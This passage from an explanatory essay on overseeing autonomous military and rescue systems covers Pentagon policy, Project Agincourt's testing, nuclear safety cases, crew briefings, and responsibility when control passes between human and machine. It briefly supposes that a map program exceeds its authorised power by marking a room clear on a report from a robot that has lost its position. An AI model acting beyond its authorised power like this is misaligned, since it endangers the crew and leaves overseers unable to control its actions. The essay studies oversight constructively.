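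Outsiders can hardly judge how well the reviews work. In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

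President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but also for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

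The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine's chapter on the future envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

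A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require it. This matters to operators because someone who monitors a machine has to notice an error and stop it in time, while someone who initiates each action can prevent the error by doing nothing. Most teams in the Arizona aircraft experiment missed the hijacking while monitoring in this way.

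Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon, so it would cover the mine-detecting drones that the US directive would leave out. It makes named senior officers responsible for overseeing AI and requires teams to manage risks over a system's whole life. Like the US directive, it is an internal rule, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the ministry's assurance that people follow it.

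### Whether exercises and combat should decide

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched Project Agincourt, a year-long effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that autonomous systems will be tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and that the results will determine which ones to expand quickly. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

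The best argument for this approach is that the results of a slow evaluation may no longer matter. By the time testers finish with one version of the software, the opponent has changed its jamming and the developer has changed the software. An exercise can test the current version with a real crew against an opponent who is trying to win, so it tests the team as well as its members. Delay also leads to deaths. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on defences against drones, under which commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system.

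Suppose a new defence would save three soldiers at a base over the next six months, but evaluating it first would delay its use by that long. The evaluators might find a fault that would otherwise kill 20 friendly troops before anyone fixed it. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, testing first saves two lives on average and loses three, so the commander should field the system now. If the chance is 20%, testing first saves four lives on average, so the commander should wait.

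Critics worry that exercises will miss rare failures that are too serious to discover in war. If a drone attacks its own side once in 1,000 missions, 50 exercise missions have a 95% chance of not revealing it (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Ten thousand missions in the field would produce about ten such attacks. The best entrant in a competition may also not be good enough. Combat records tend to omit failures, as in Ukraine, where an operator may never learn what a drone hit.

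In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents that lead allies to withdraw access to their bases. Testing for accidental faults would not detect this vulnerability, and an opponent might save the attack for a war instead of revealing it in a skirmish.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's existing checks are weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at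 an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The group that helps manage training in these principles had also filled only three of its ten posts by February. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect AI.

The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests, since the 2023 directive already requires realistic tests against adaptive opponents and a good exercise could provide them. They disagree about who judges the results and when. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a military task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment, so the same organisation would both test and use a system. A Senate proposal would similarly give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Another Senate provision would require the Pentagon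 to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Exercises are a good place to collect evidence, but people who gain nothing from fielding a system should set the pass mark beforehand and see every attempt, including aborted ones. As a partial compromise, the drone-defence order lets officials approve a system for a limited time or under conditions while the paperwork continues, if tests indicate a low or manageable risk. This could work well if someone has the power to withdraw approval and does so when the conditions no longer hold.

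Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but they include no date for agreeing how to test the machines.

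### How a nuclear site decides

At British nuclear sites, the people who want to do a job are separate from those who can forbid it. A site's operator needs a licence from the independent Office for Nuclear Regulation, and every licence has the same 36 standard conditions. The operator has to write a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, identifying the limits the work must stay within. Other conditions cover training, modifications, commissioning in stages and periodic reviews of the safety case.

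Before sending a robot into a contaminated room, the operator has to show that it will not damage a pipe or block the way to a valve there. The manufacturer can supply test results, but the operator has to make the argument for that room. A robot that is safe in one room may need a different safety argument in another. If engineers later change the robot's software, they have to assess the change. The more harm the change could do, the more thoroughly they have to assess it.

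Commissioning a robot in stages can combine independent control with learning from use. The robot might work first in a mock-up, then in a clean room, and finally near radiation, with a decision to continue or stop after each stage. An army could similarly allow a drone to scout before allowing it to strike.

Nuclear operators have advantages over armies and fire crews because they know their buildings, can usually postpone a job, and seldom face an opponent who changes the layout. A fire service could not write a new safety case for each office during an emergency, but it could write one in advance for a class of buildings and give the commander a short list of conditions that exclude a building from it.

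### What a crew receives

The firefighter at the door won't read a safety case that may run to hundreds of pages, but she needs to know the few limits and instructions it depends on. If the safety case relies on her checking each green room with her own detector, but nobody tells her to, the one-in-10,000 claim does not apply to her.

For weapons, the US directive addresses this by requiring military departments to certify that they have trained operators in what a system can do, and to review that training periodically so that it covers the system's limits under enemy action. The controls must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the machine each perform. Under the order on drone defences, a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely. Rescue workers who use unarmed robots need the same things, since they named broken sensors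 and unstable links among their main obstacles.

Webb and Hunt propose a pre-mission plan that would set out which tasks a robot may do alone, which need supervision and which a person must do by remote control. It would state what triggers a change, who is then responsible, and what the robots must report, including when they are uncertain. It would also list forbidden actions and physical limits.

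In the office building, the plan might give the firefighter at the entrance control of a robot whenever its estimated position is uncertain by more than a metre. She may need ten seconds to put down the radio, look at the video and understand where the robot is. At half a metre per second, the robot would travel five metres in that time, perhaps into the stairwell. The plan must therefore specify what the robot does while it waits for her and what it does if she never responds.

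A crew that borrows robots from a neighbouring service will have little time for this. Webb and Hunt suggest standardising these plans within a field such as the emergency services. If grey meant "unsearched" on every service's tablet, the crew would have one less thing to learn. Webb and Hunt consider it an open question whether briefing people on a robot's weaknesses works best hours, days or weeks beforehand.

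A crew cannot learn from printed instructions that a sensor failed two minutes ago, so the tablet has to show the age of each reading, the state of each link and whether the robot is still within its limits. At least one of these indications should come from equipment that the robot does not control, such as a radio beacon that measures the robot's position.

### Who answers when a task changes hands

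A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. This is clear, but it may be unfair to an operator who takes control two seconds before a collision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

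*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes a stricter rule for teams that reassign tasks automatically. An inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or post in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. So each member, human or machine, has an "authorised power", a list of what it may do without asking its superior. Anything else is forbidden. If none of a machine's options is on the list, it must take a safe action and report the problem.

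A robot in the office building might have authority to search corridors and send readings, but not to mark a room as clear after losing its position. The map program could suggest a room to the firefighter but not order the firefighter into it. If the program then marked a room green based on a report from a robot that had lost its position, investigators would know that the program had exceeded its authority, and could ask who designed or approved that version. If the program had stayed within its authority, they could ask who set the limits.

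The scheme restricts what learning software can do even when nobody can explain its choices. But every request for permission takes some of the leader's attention. The paper proposes monitoring the leader's workload and warning of overload, though a warning doesn't give the leader more time. Strict limits could also stop a robot from doing something sensible that nobody had thought to authorise.

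British road law offers a model for handing control from a machine to a person. The Law Commissions of England and Scotland concluded that numbered levels of autonomy had no legal meaning, because a vehicle either drives itself or it does not. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable for the way an authorised car drives itself. If the car asks that person to take over, the protection continues for a set transition period, which allows them time to take control.

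A hybrid team is harder to fit into this scheme because it can divide one task among several members. During a search, a robot may steer itself while a program chooses its route and a person watches for casualties. A fire service should at least log who held each task, when they accepted it and what their screen showed at that moment. Without the screen record, an inquiry could establish that a firefighter was in control but not whether she had any chance to prevent an accident.

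### A one-page briefing

*Illustration only, with invented figures: two robots, a map program and two firefighters at a suspected gas leak in an office building.*

| Question | What the crew should know |
|---|---|
| What can each member do? | The robots detect natural gas up to 1.5 metres above the floor and can miss gas under a ceiling. They cannot climb stairs. Batteries last 70 minutes. Green means "no reading above the alarm level in the last two minutes". It never means "mask off". |
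| How does one failure affect the others? | Both robots use the same gas sensor. If one misses gas, treat every room as unsearched. If a robot falls or loses its position, ignore all its rooms since its last confirmed position. |
| What happens if links or sensors fail? | A robot out of contact searches for five more minutes and then turns back. Its rooms turn grey after two minutes. If it has not returned after 12 minutes, assume it is lost. Nobody fetches it without the commander's order. |
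| How could you spot a compromised member? | Check every room at the door with your own detector. Stop using the map if your detector finds gas in a green room, or if a robot's video and map position disagree. Silence may only mean a thick wall. |
| Who can take over? | The firefighter at the entrance can drive one robot at a time and needs about ten seconds to start. The robot waits clear of doorways. If the link is down, nobody can drive it. Only the commander sends people in. |
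| When does this page expire? | When the software is no longer version 4.2, when a robot goes missing, or when anyone suspects a deliberate leak. Then treat all rooms as unsearched and call the duty engineer. |

The service should test the page on a crew that has never seen the robots. It could give them two minutes to read it, take it away, and show them a room marked green on the tablet. If anyone reaches for their mask, the service should change the colour before adding another line to the briefing.
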